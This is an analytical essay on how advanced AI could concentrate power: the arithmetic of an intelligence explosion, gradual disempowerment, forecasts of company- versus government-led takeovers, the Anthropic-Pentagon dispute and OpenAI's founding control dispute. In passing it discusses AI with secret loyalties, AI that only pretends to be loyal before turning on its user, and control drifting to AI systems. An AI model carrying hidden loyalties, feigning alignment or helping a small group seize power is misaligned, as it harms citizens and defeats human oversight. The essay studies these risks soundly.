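Exclusive access to the most capable AI is dangerous even if the AI has no secret loyalties. A few executives or officials might keep the best model to themselves, perhaps for sensible security reasons, and gain better advice, better hacking tools and more persuasive propaganda than anyone else. They would also be the only people with AI good enough to find secret loyalties in other systems.

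A coup could happen even if several companies shared the lead, though the authors think the risk would be much higher with only one. It could also happen if alignment failed. A plotter could use AI that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup might work until the AI turned on him.

Mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record is less reassuring if AI might replace the human soldiers past plotters needed. Their armies are also slow to buy new equipment, which is a better defence because it gives legislatures and courts time to object. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. She would prefer steady adoption to a long delay followed by a rush, because an army that had bought little AI would have little practice in checking it.

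### How a lead of months could become a lead of years

A company is unlikely to overpower a government if its rivals sell AI that is nearly as good. The leading companies are only months apart, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that such a lead could become enormous in an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each improvement speeds up the next.

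Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI's future, compares AI to cars, which the police need once criminals have them. Similarly, governments will increasingly need AI to find fraud, repair insecure software and defend against other countries' AI. If one company's system were far better than all the others, people would have to rely on the company's own AI to protect them from the company.

The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. At today's pace, the leader is ahead by six months of progress. Now suppose a company's research goes ten times faster as soon as its AI can do the work of its researchers. The leader reaches that point in month 0 and the rival in month 6. The table shows how far each company is past that point, in months of progress at today's pace.

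| Month | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

If AI progress sped up to ten times today's pace, a rival six months behind the leading company would, after six months, be behind by five years of progress at today's pace. That is longer than the four years since ChatGPT came out. A company that far ahead might have systems that its rivals could neither match nor understand.

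Cotra describes two ways the leader might use such an advantage. It could sell the government AI trained to obey the company's chief executive, and the police and the army would then depend on that AI. Or it could keep its best AI for itself and quickly develop weapons that threatened even the American military. She calls the second possibility plausible, depending on how fast AI improves.

### Would the lead last?

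The example assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader's AI. If the rival could rent that AI and do its own research five times faster from month 0, it would reach the same point in a little over five weeks. The gap would then settle at 12 months of progress instead of 60. But the leader would have a strong reason not to rent out its best model, and companies already use some models internally without releasing them.

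The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose each company's research goes ten times faster for only three months before returning to today's pace, perhaps because the easy discoveries run out. The leader would be 33 months ahead in month 6, but the rival would then speed up too and cut the gap back to six months by month 9. This temporary lead would matter only if the leader could quickly turn it into something lasting, such as control of a government.

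A rival with more chips might even overtake the leader, because it could run more AI systems to do research. Google's large stock of chips might then be a bigger advantage than it is now.

Tenfold acceleration is an assumption rather than a measurement, and it is a demanding one. Suppose AI does a fraction p of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of:

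1 ÷ (1 − p)

If programming took a third of a research team's time and AI did all of it, research would go only 1.5 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the time it takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. This calculation leaves out useful experiments that people would not have had time to try, so the real benefit could be larger. Still, it shows why AI writing a large share of the code doesn't imply an intelligence explosion.

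The leading companies' products have also remained similar. In June 2026 Cotra described ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. This is decent evidence that no company had yet used its own AI to pull far ahead, but weaker evidence about the future, because in the example the gap grows from 6 to 33 months of progress in a single quarter.

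### Better software, the same factories

An AI system might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. Factories take years to build, and machine tools are scarce. A company with no human staff left would still depend on TSMC for more chips, and TSMC could refuse to cooperate. Hadshar agrees that compute shortages could slow the growth of an AI workforce, but she still expects money to buy labour faster than it does now.

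Robots could eventually speed up physical work too. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they acknowledge that today's robots are far from matching people at every task, and the lower cost applies only once the factories have been built.

Their better reply is that a coup doesn't require a new army. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the other forces didn't intervene. A small group that controlled part of an automated army might do the same, especially if it could convince everyone else that it had already won.

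Slow production is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a company could build what it needs to dominate the world in a few months. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of a coup in a country whose army already relies on AI, because the plotters would take over existing weapons. Even then, they would rule only one country, and other countries would still have their own armies.

### Power without a seizure

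A few people might also come to dominate everyone else without breaking any laws. Hadshar thinks this deserves more attention. She helped write the report on coups, but she puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening.

Employers and customers spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of the world's income. If AI did that work, much of the money would go to the owners of AI systems, chips and other capital. Competition between AI companies could lower their prices and let customers share the benefits, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power workers had when employers needed them.

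Governments might then depend less on their citizens. A government that lives off income taxes has a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and at work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would have more reason to please them. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live off oil or diamonds often treat their people badly. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, which is a healthy democracy, but 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea, which are not.

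Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when it found oil, in which case other established democracies might also survive large AI revenues. Or it may have stayed democratic because it never depended on oil as heavily as the others. Three examples are too few to tell which explanation is right, and no established democracy has faced anything comparable to AI providing nearly all government revenue, if that were to happen.

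The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out to Hadshar that retired and unemployed people can vote, so political rights don't depend only on economic usefulness. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagines elections in which party insiders rely on biased AI to choose candidates, and voters, who no longer have jobs, pick whoever offers the largest handouts. In this scenario, most people grow richer, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment. She expects some redistribution of wealth, but thinks people who live on handouts are in a weaker position than people who can go on strike.

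In a more extreme version, one company or country outgrows everyone else. Suppose a company starts with 1 percent of the world's income and doubles its income every year, while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its income to theirs would grow by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.94, each year. To reach 99 percent of the world's income, the company would need that ratio to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase, which would take about 14 years.

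Such growth would be extremely hard to sustain. The company would need land, energy and raw materials that belong to other people, and governments could tax it or break it up. Hadshar calls this route speculative and says it would probably require a large intelligence explosion.

### Who ends up in charge?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and security forces, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, people lose influence, even if each replacement is small and seems sensible. Voting and consumer choice also become less effective ways to control institutions.

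The losses can reinforce one another. A company that earns more by replacing its staff with AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour AI. Officials who rely on AI for advice may then find those rules reasonable, and people who get their news from AI may agree.

Hadshar differs from Kulveit and colleagues on who ends up in charge. In Hadshar's account, a handful of people make all the important decisions, with AI as their workforce. Kulveit and colleagues think power may pass to the AI systems themselves, leaving even the rich and powerful without much influence. A chief executive who kept overruling an AI system that was better at business would lose ground to rivals who didn't. After a few years of accepting its advice, he might still own the company and sign every decision, but his control would be only formal.

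Citizens who had lost their influence might not notice whether a few people ruled or competition had pushed every company and government into deferring to AI, but the possible remedies would differ. People could in principle bargain with a few rulers, replace them or outlive them. If competition were the cause, removing the people at the top would change little, because their successors would be under the same pressure.

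One outcome might also lead to the other. A small group could use AI to gain power over everyone else and then become so dependent on the AI that they lose control themselves.

### Who would try to stop it?

Almost nobody would benefit from extreme power concentration. Ordinary people would lose their say, and so would most billionaires, generals and heads of rival AI companies. Qureshi put this objection to Hadshar, who took it seriously but doubted that a shared interest in preventing such concentration would be enough to stop it. Events might move too fast for institutions to respond, or people might not understand what was happening until it was too late. She also noted that companies and countries are already racing for dominance in AI, although most of them can't win.

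Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice a plot because they see unreleased models, and some would probably alert the public if they found evidence of one. But they might not act quickly. Sutskever considered trying to remove Altman for at least a year before he did anything. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would also have fewer people who could raise the alarm, and those who remained might be the chief executive's closest allies.

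In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that proponents of the theory of gradual disempowerment trace how each loss of influence leads to the next as society slides towards catastrophe, but neglect the ways people fight back. He points out that expectations can change events, as when a rumour that a sound bank will fail causes a run that ruins it. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may strike, protest or vote for restrictions long before it could do so.

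The polls give Jedlička's argument some support, since most Americans want stricter rules for AI, even if they rank it low among political issues. But resistance would have to come early enough to work, because a general strike, for example, can't paralyse an economy that runs on AI instead of workers. His objection is therefore most convincing for the slow route, which gives people years to react. It is less convincing for an intelligence explosion that lasts a few months, unless people act before it starts.

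AI could make resistance easier too. It can check facts, explain complicated laws and search public records far more cheaply than human experts, which might help citizens and journalists notice abuses of power. Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to find out what is true, but she fears that the powerful will gain even more from AI, since they have more data and can afford to run more copies of better models.

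Hadshar also expects people to rely on AI to decide what deserves their attention, which would let a company slant what they see. Widespread distrust of AI companies offers some protection, and she accepts that people might stop using obviously biased systems. She worries more about subtle bias, especially in the tools used by journalists and judges. A judge who suspected the leading company's AI was misleading her could consult a competitor's, but only if a competitor still had a model good enough to find the mistake.

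## Is a company or a government more likely to take that power?

People who worry about extreme power concentration disagree about whether a chief executive or a head of government who wanted to rule with AI would be closer to doing so. The head of government would already have an army but would usually have to get the best models from a company, whose chief executive would have no army.

### One forecaster's numbers

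*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment, there is about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The essay, written under a pseudonym, came out on 26 November in the newsletter of Forethought, which also published the report on AI-enabled coups.

The essay describes several routes to such an outcome and gives a probability for each. Routes involving heads of government account for most of the 23 percent. The two most likely are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent.

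An autocrat has a head start because he already controls the army, the courts and the press. He would need AI to keep that control and to outdo other countries. AI would probably help him keep control. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says AI offers authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, though it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Outdoing other countries would be much harder, because an autocracy such as China would have to overtake American companies that have better access to the most advanced chips.

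The leading AI companies are in the United States, but courts, Congress and elections limit what an American president can do with their products. If a company gave a president AI that did the work of officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, those limits would weaken.

The main reason nonplus gives for the low figure of 8 percent is that the head of an AI company would have to get past their own government, which could see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figure presumably excludes partnerships with a head of government, since a company with the president on its side would have little to fear from the government.

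### How firm are the estimates?

All of these figures depend on one person's judgement. nonplus describes the ranges as wide and says the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Such a model can make an author's guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence.

Small changes in guesses can also change the result a great deal. Suppose (this is an illustration, not the essay's model) that a chief executive would have to gain a huge lead in AI, hide it from the government, use it to take over the country, and then extend that control to the rest of the world. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be:

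0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6 percent

If each step has a 40 percent chance of working, the overall chance is under 3 percent, and if each has a 60 percent chance, it is 13 percent. Nobody can tell by intuition whether hiding a lead from the government has a 40 or a 60 percent chance of working.

The ranking of governments above companies is only slightly more reliable than the numbers themselves. Nonplus gives company leaders 8 percent, which leaves 15 percent for everyone else. Someone who thought company leaders were twice as likely to succeed would give them 16 percent, about level with everyone else.

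The 23 percent also depends on its two conditions. To get an overall probability, let q be the chance that both conditions hold, and r the chance that a tiny group takes control if at least one of them fails:

overall probability = q × 23% + (1 − q) × r

For example, someone might think superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and that alignment would then have a 50 percent chance of being solved. That makes q 40 percent, so the routes in the essay would contribute about 9 percentage points, of which company leaders would account for about 3. If r were 5 percent, it would add another 3 points, for a total of about 12 percent. (A few people might take over with AI that fell short of superintelligence, for instance.)

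Someone who gave alignment only a 10 percent chance of success would put the chance from the same routes below 2 percent. That wouldn't reassure them, because they would expect AI that nobody controls.

### Would the government notice in time?

The low estimate for company leaders assumes that governments are watching them. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team that wrote the two *AI 2027* scenarios, is less confident and calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could in effect become dictator of the world. A government can't stop a takeover it hasn't noticed, and AI with secret loyalties could give a company influence over officials who thought they were using an ordinary product.

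The American government spends little on examining AI. Its centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $10 million of revenue in about 80 minutes. Intelligence agencies have far more money and could also monitor AI companies, but they would need people who could understand what they found.

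If the government did notice, it would have plenty of ways to respond. Data centres are huge, can't be moved and need a great deal of electricity. Officials could cut off the power, seize the buildings or arrest the executives. The federal government also spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly 100 times Anthropic's annualised revenue. Comparisons that make AI companies look as large as countries often compare a company's market value, which reflects all its expected future profits, with a country's income in a single year.

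In one *AI 2027* scenario, the government acts in time and partly nationalises AI, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of a committee that oversees it. *AI 2027* regards even this as an undesirable concentration of power. If the committee had fewer than 25 members and answered to nobody, it would also meet nonplus's standard for a few people controlling the future, although neither the company nor the government had seized power from the other.

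### The East India Company

The usual historical example of a company that became a government is the East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* recounts how it built its own army, waged wars, collected taxes and governed territory. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India.

William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the East India Company, thinks American technology companies are gaining similar unchecked power. Common Dreams quotes his argument in The New York Times that the instruments for dismantling such power "still exist" but that governments lack the "political nerve" to use them. A Daily Sabah column compares the East India Company with SpaceX because armies rely on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for communications. It claims that SpaceX is far more powerful than the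 East India Company was and less subject to outside control.

The claim about outside control looks wrong. SpaceX has no army, and its most ambitious plans need permission that the government can refuse. In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission approved its plan to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026).

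The East India Company never overpowered its own government either. It traded under a royal charter that gave it a monopoly. When it ran out of money in 1772, it had to ask the British government for a loan, and Parliament began to regulate it the following year. In 1858, after a rebellion in India, the Crown took over its territories. This supports nonplus's view that a company's hardest obstacle is its own government.

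A government's ability to restrain a company is much less reassuring for people in other countries. The British government could restrain the East India Company, but Indians had no vote in Britain. An AI company could similarly obey the US government while gaining great power over countries that depended on its models and couldn't regulate it. It might even gain that power on the US government's behalf. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) argues that technology companies are increasingly instruments of state power, as the East India Company was for the Crown, and gives Nvidia under Trump as an example.

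### A seat at the table

Companies can influence governments without ruling anyone. In June 2026 the AI executives Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in France and, according to Obsolete, sat at the same table. In *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, Mukunda (2026), a Bloomberg columnist who teaches leadership at Yale, objects that the executives represent only themselves and their investors. He argues that power, unlike wealth, cannot increase for everyone, so if the executives sit as equals, the people who represent everyone else have less of it.

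The seating plan is weak evidence, though. Power in Weber's sense means getting one's way when others object, and an invited guest can speak but the hosts still decide what to do. Mukunda acknowledges that the executives were invited, but he worries that company bosses could one day decide which presidents and prime ministers to invite.

Election spending is better evidence, because it can remove politicians who object. Leading the Future, a political fund that favored light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. He lost his primary, which reportedly drew more than $29 million in spending.

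Bores might have lost anyway, as most candidates in a crowded primary do. But the spending could influence politicians elsewhere who saw what happened to him. As Mukunda puts it, "Fear can do its work for you." Counting the races the industry won or lost would miss a senator who quietly drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target. The money is also small by the industry's standards, since $100 million is about half a day's revenue for Anthropic.

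AI companies don't all want the same thing from politicians. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation, while others in the industry funded the opposing side. Voters who wanted strict rules gained an ally, but one that relied on an AI company that could withdraw its support. Money didn't decide the 2026 elections as a whole, since the Democrats won Congress despite Musk's enormous donations to Republicans. Companies spend on elections because governments can still make rules that hurt them.

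### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to allow any lawful use of its AI model Claude. Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either but that a supplier shouldn't dictate what the armed forces do with its product.

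Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February pass. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits.

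Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a supply-chain designation that the government had also made under a separate law. The rulings shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies while the cases continued.

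Anthropic's supporters can argue that a company acted as a check on a government. Once AI does the work of a ruler's subordinates, the company that makes it may be the last organisation able to refuse an order. Mass surveillance, for example, used to require thousands of people to read and listen, and they could refuse. If Claude could do their work, the government would depend on Anthropic's cooperation instead of theirs.

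The opposing argument is that Anthropic was using power nobody had given it. Americans can vote out the president and Congress they elect to decide how to defend the country, but not Amodei. The two limits may be wise, but a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid something most voters want, or demand favours in exchange for giving the army access.

Competition among companies with comparable models keeps any one of them from dictating to the state, but it also makes it easier for the state to get around a company's objections. Because OpenAI was ready to sign, Anthropic could keep its own product out of certain uses but couldn't deny the government capable AI. Its refusal resembled those of Nixon's attorney general and his deputy, who both left office rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor but couldn't stop a third official from doing it. If Anthropic had been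 the only company with a suitable model, its refusal would have been a veto over military policy.

The dispute also bears on nonplus's claim that governments can stop an AI company. The administration could hurt Anthropic badly within hours, and it had threatened to compel the company's cooperation under a 1950 law. But it needed six months to move the military off Claude, which suggests that it already depended on the product. A court also blocked some of its measures within a month. A government that relied on one company for most of its AI would find it harder to punish that company.

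Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. But Anthropic is a poor example of a company escaping state control, because it lost its Pentagon business and what protection it had came from the courts rather than its own strength.

### Should the state control AI?

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI, much as early nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats and later states took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He expects this because the dangers to national security are real. Some AI systems can already carry out serious cyberattacks, and future ones may help people design pathogens.

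Obsolete makes a similar comparison, to an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was "merely open" to governments having a say in their use. Most people would find that absurd, and Amodei himself has written that a security official might describe powerful AI as possibly the worst national security threat ever. If that description is right, it is hard to see why a private company should be in charge of the technology.

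Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. Obsolete replies that he doesn't seem willing to be fully subordinate to any government or group of governments. He prefers joint governance by several democracies, which he says would take years to build, but he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If it arrived that soon, the companies would still be in charge.

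Amodei may be right even though he has an obvious interest in keeping his company. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how AI will affect free societies, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that states are a special danger. He thinks AI may let a state do without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, because it could collect revenue from data centres instead of wages. Ball says he writes only for himself, but an argument that governments are the threat is convenient for his employer.

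Defenders of state control can reply that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts. That is a real advantage today, but it depends on a president leaving office when he loses an election and on someone enforcing court rulings against him. Both require soldiers and officials who would disobey an illegal order to ignore the vote or the ruling. If AI that obeyed the president replaced those people, he could do as he liked even if the law still made him accountable to the public.

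So democratic governments may deserve more trust than companies with today's AI, yet be more dangerous with AI that can run an army. Leicht tries to address both possibilities. He considers state control inevitable but fears it will put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that also spread some of the power.

The United States has moved in the direction he feared. Leicht noted over the summer that control of AI policy was shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. Intelligence officials are used to keeping secrets, which helps protect a dangerous model from thieves but makes it harder for Congress and the public to find out who is using the model and for what.

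Trump has shown little interest in limits on his own role. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact in November 2027 to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press. AI controlled by a strong president would still be under human control, so the compact would do little about concentrated power unless it also specified who should have that control.

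### When a president and a company work together

A partnership between a head of government and an AI company would remove the main obstacle each would face in taking power alone. The company would not have to worry about the government shutting it down, and the leader would get AI that could do the work of people who might disobey orders. Companies and governments normally check each other, but in this case neither would want to.

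A partnership between the government and AI companies could begin as ordinary policy. In July 2026, Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Populists on the left and right praised the idea, as did the AI companies. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire founder of Bloomberg, attacked it in a column.

A public stake would appeal to voters, who would share in the profits if AI made a few companies enormously rich. It would also give the government a financial reason to protect those companies. If the government owned 10 percent of Anthropic and the company were worth $2 trillion, the stake would be worth $200 billion, and a safety rule that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the government $20 billion. The president might also gain influence over the company, especially if the shares came with votes or a board seat.

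Governments and companies can become entangled without one owning the other. Sharma and Monalisa write in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private companies build. One of their examples is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. The government gives the orders, but the company's software affects what officials can see and whom they suspect, so each can blame the other if something goes wrong.

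David Rothkopf, a former official in the Clinton administration, worries about technology executives' personal ties to Trump. On 2 December 2026 he warned that Trump risked concentrating power among technology billionaires, and questioned whether agencies could regulate executives with so much political influence. He cited the approval of SpaceX's satellites and permission for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, to run a clinical trial. IBTimes UK points out that neither decision is evidence that Musk got improper favours or that Trump intervened. Regulators might well have approved both even if the president had disliked Musk.

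Huang's return to Nvidia is a clearer case of a president affecting who runs a company, since Trump said he had played a key role, but it falls far short of a joint seizure of power. Presidents have often had favourite businessmen, and a government that wants to regulate AI has to talk to the companies that make it. Trump's voluntary accord with six technology companies in September could be a step towards oversight or a closer alliance, depending on whether outsiders can check what they do.

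A president and an AI company's leader who worked together to take power might fall out. Musk spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024, worked for his administration, and was insulting him in public by June 2025. Leaders who both want to be in charge may not share power for long, though a president who already had the AI he needed might not care if its maker turned against him.

Congress is in the best position to watch such a partnership, because it can demand documents from the government and companies. Two House committees questioned Huang in private on 1 December, and members of both parties expressed concerns afterwards. Democrats, who take over Congress in January, say AI's rapid growth requires action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Rothkopf doubted that congressional scrutiny would be enough and suggested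 that real change might require a Democratic president after the 2028 election. That president would inherit the same contracts and AI systems, so Congress would have just as much reason to watch how they were used.

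## What did OpenAI's founders fight over, and what did the trial settle?

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 to keep Google from controlling AI. Two years later they were arguing about whether Elon Musk would control it instead. A jury heard the dispute in 2026, and Musk lost because he had sued too late.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this email and many others that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

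Musk was especially afraid of Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a competitor, so this doesn't show what DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wanted. Two months later Musk said the founders had created OpenAI so that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person". Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

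But the founders planned for a small group, rather than the public, to decide what to do with AI. In June 2015 Altman suggested a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious how, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to everything. The group never took this form, but the plan would have given five unelected people the power that the founders didn't want Google to have.

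The founders didn't plan to publish all their research forever. Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, as long as everyone benefited from the result. Musk answered "Yup". His lawyers later accused OpenAI of abandoning its commitment to open source.

### Billions for computers

Musk told his co-founders to announce $1 billion of funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He gave about $38 million, which still made him one of the largest donors.

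In 2017 the founders realised that they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. (Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments alone now come to about 90 times as much.)

Musk had suggested a company with a parallel non-profit before OpenAI launched. In July 2017, according to a message from Brockman, Musk said a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. In August, OpenAI's software beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

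OpenAI chose these messages to defend itself against Musk (OpenAI, 2024). They are good evidence of what people wrote, but OpenAI had no reason to publish any that helped his case.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted to be chief executive of the new company. He also wanted 50 to 60 percent of its shares and sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it, according to Shivon Zilis, who acted as his liaison with OpenAI.

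The board would have most of the power, though, so seats mattered more than shares. In an email on the night of 12 September 2017, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever fill three more seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably 16, while his four seats stayed the same. His share of the votes would be:

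4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57 percent at first, 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33 percent later, and 4 ÷ 16 = 25 percent in the end

He called 25 percent the minimum he was comfortable with. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto such a board opposed the founders.

However, the same email required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director. Musk would appoint four of the seven directors, and any two directors could block an addition, so his majority would shrink only if his own appointees allowed it. His co-founders' directors could also block additions, but that would have kept him in charge for longer.

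Reading too much into this would be unfair. Musk said he was very tired when he wrote the email, and that in his experience a single board vote almost never decides anything. A final contract might also have guaranteed that the board would grow.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

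Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that a company on track to build AGI would matter more than any individual. The staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023 suggests that Musk was partly right, at least while an AI company still needs its researchers.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the email. They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing up to Musk when they had not. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years.

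Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told his co-founders to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

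### Tesla, and Musk's departure

The founders still needed billions of dollars. Musk proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". OpenAI says this would have given it a billion-dollar budget right away, but that its team didn't want to work at Tesla. In earlier discussions of a smaller deal, Sutskever and Brockman had worried that Tesla's duty to its shareholders would conflict with OpenAI's mission.

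On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought only a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's own AI work could prevent this. He left OpenAI's board on 20 February and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%."

Musk and OpenAI give different reasons for his departure. Musk testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks. OpenAI says he left because the others wouldn't give him control and he thought they would fail unless he had it. Both accounts may be true, and the emails give some support to each. They also show that he kept some ties to OpenAI, agreeing to continue advising it and paying its rent until September 2020.

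### Brockman's diary

Much of the best evidence for Musk's side came from Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over during the lawsuit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them at length in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In September 2017, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

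OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts. It says Brockman was considering an offer under which he and Sutskever would commit to the non-profit, give Musk two more board seats and promise not to quit for a time. Brockman thought it would be dishonest to accept and then start a company without Musk's approval, so they never accepted.

The longer extracts partly support this. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But in the judge's account, which she described as undisputed unless noted otherwise, Altman and Brockman had assured Musk that they wanted to continue with the non-profit. Brockman also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest with him about wanting a for-profit company without him.

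Musk's court filing also left out context. It said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The full notes of that call show Musk asking how to turn the non-profit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and was also a b-corp or an ordinary company. He wanted OpenAI to have a charitable purpose but wasn't insisting that it remain a charity, though he did say the non-profit should still exist in some form.

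### How the charity became a company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that would pay investors a limited return. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

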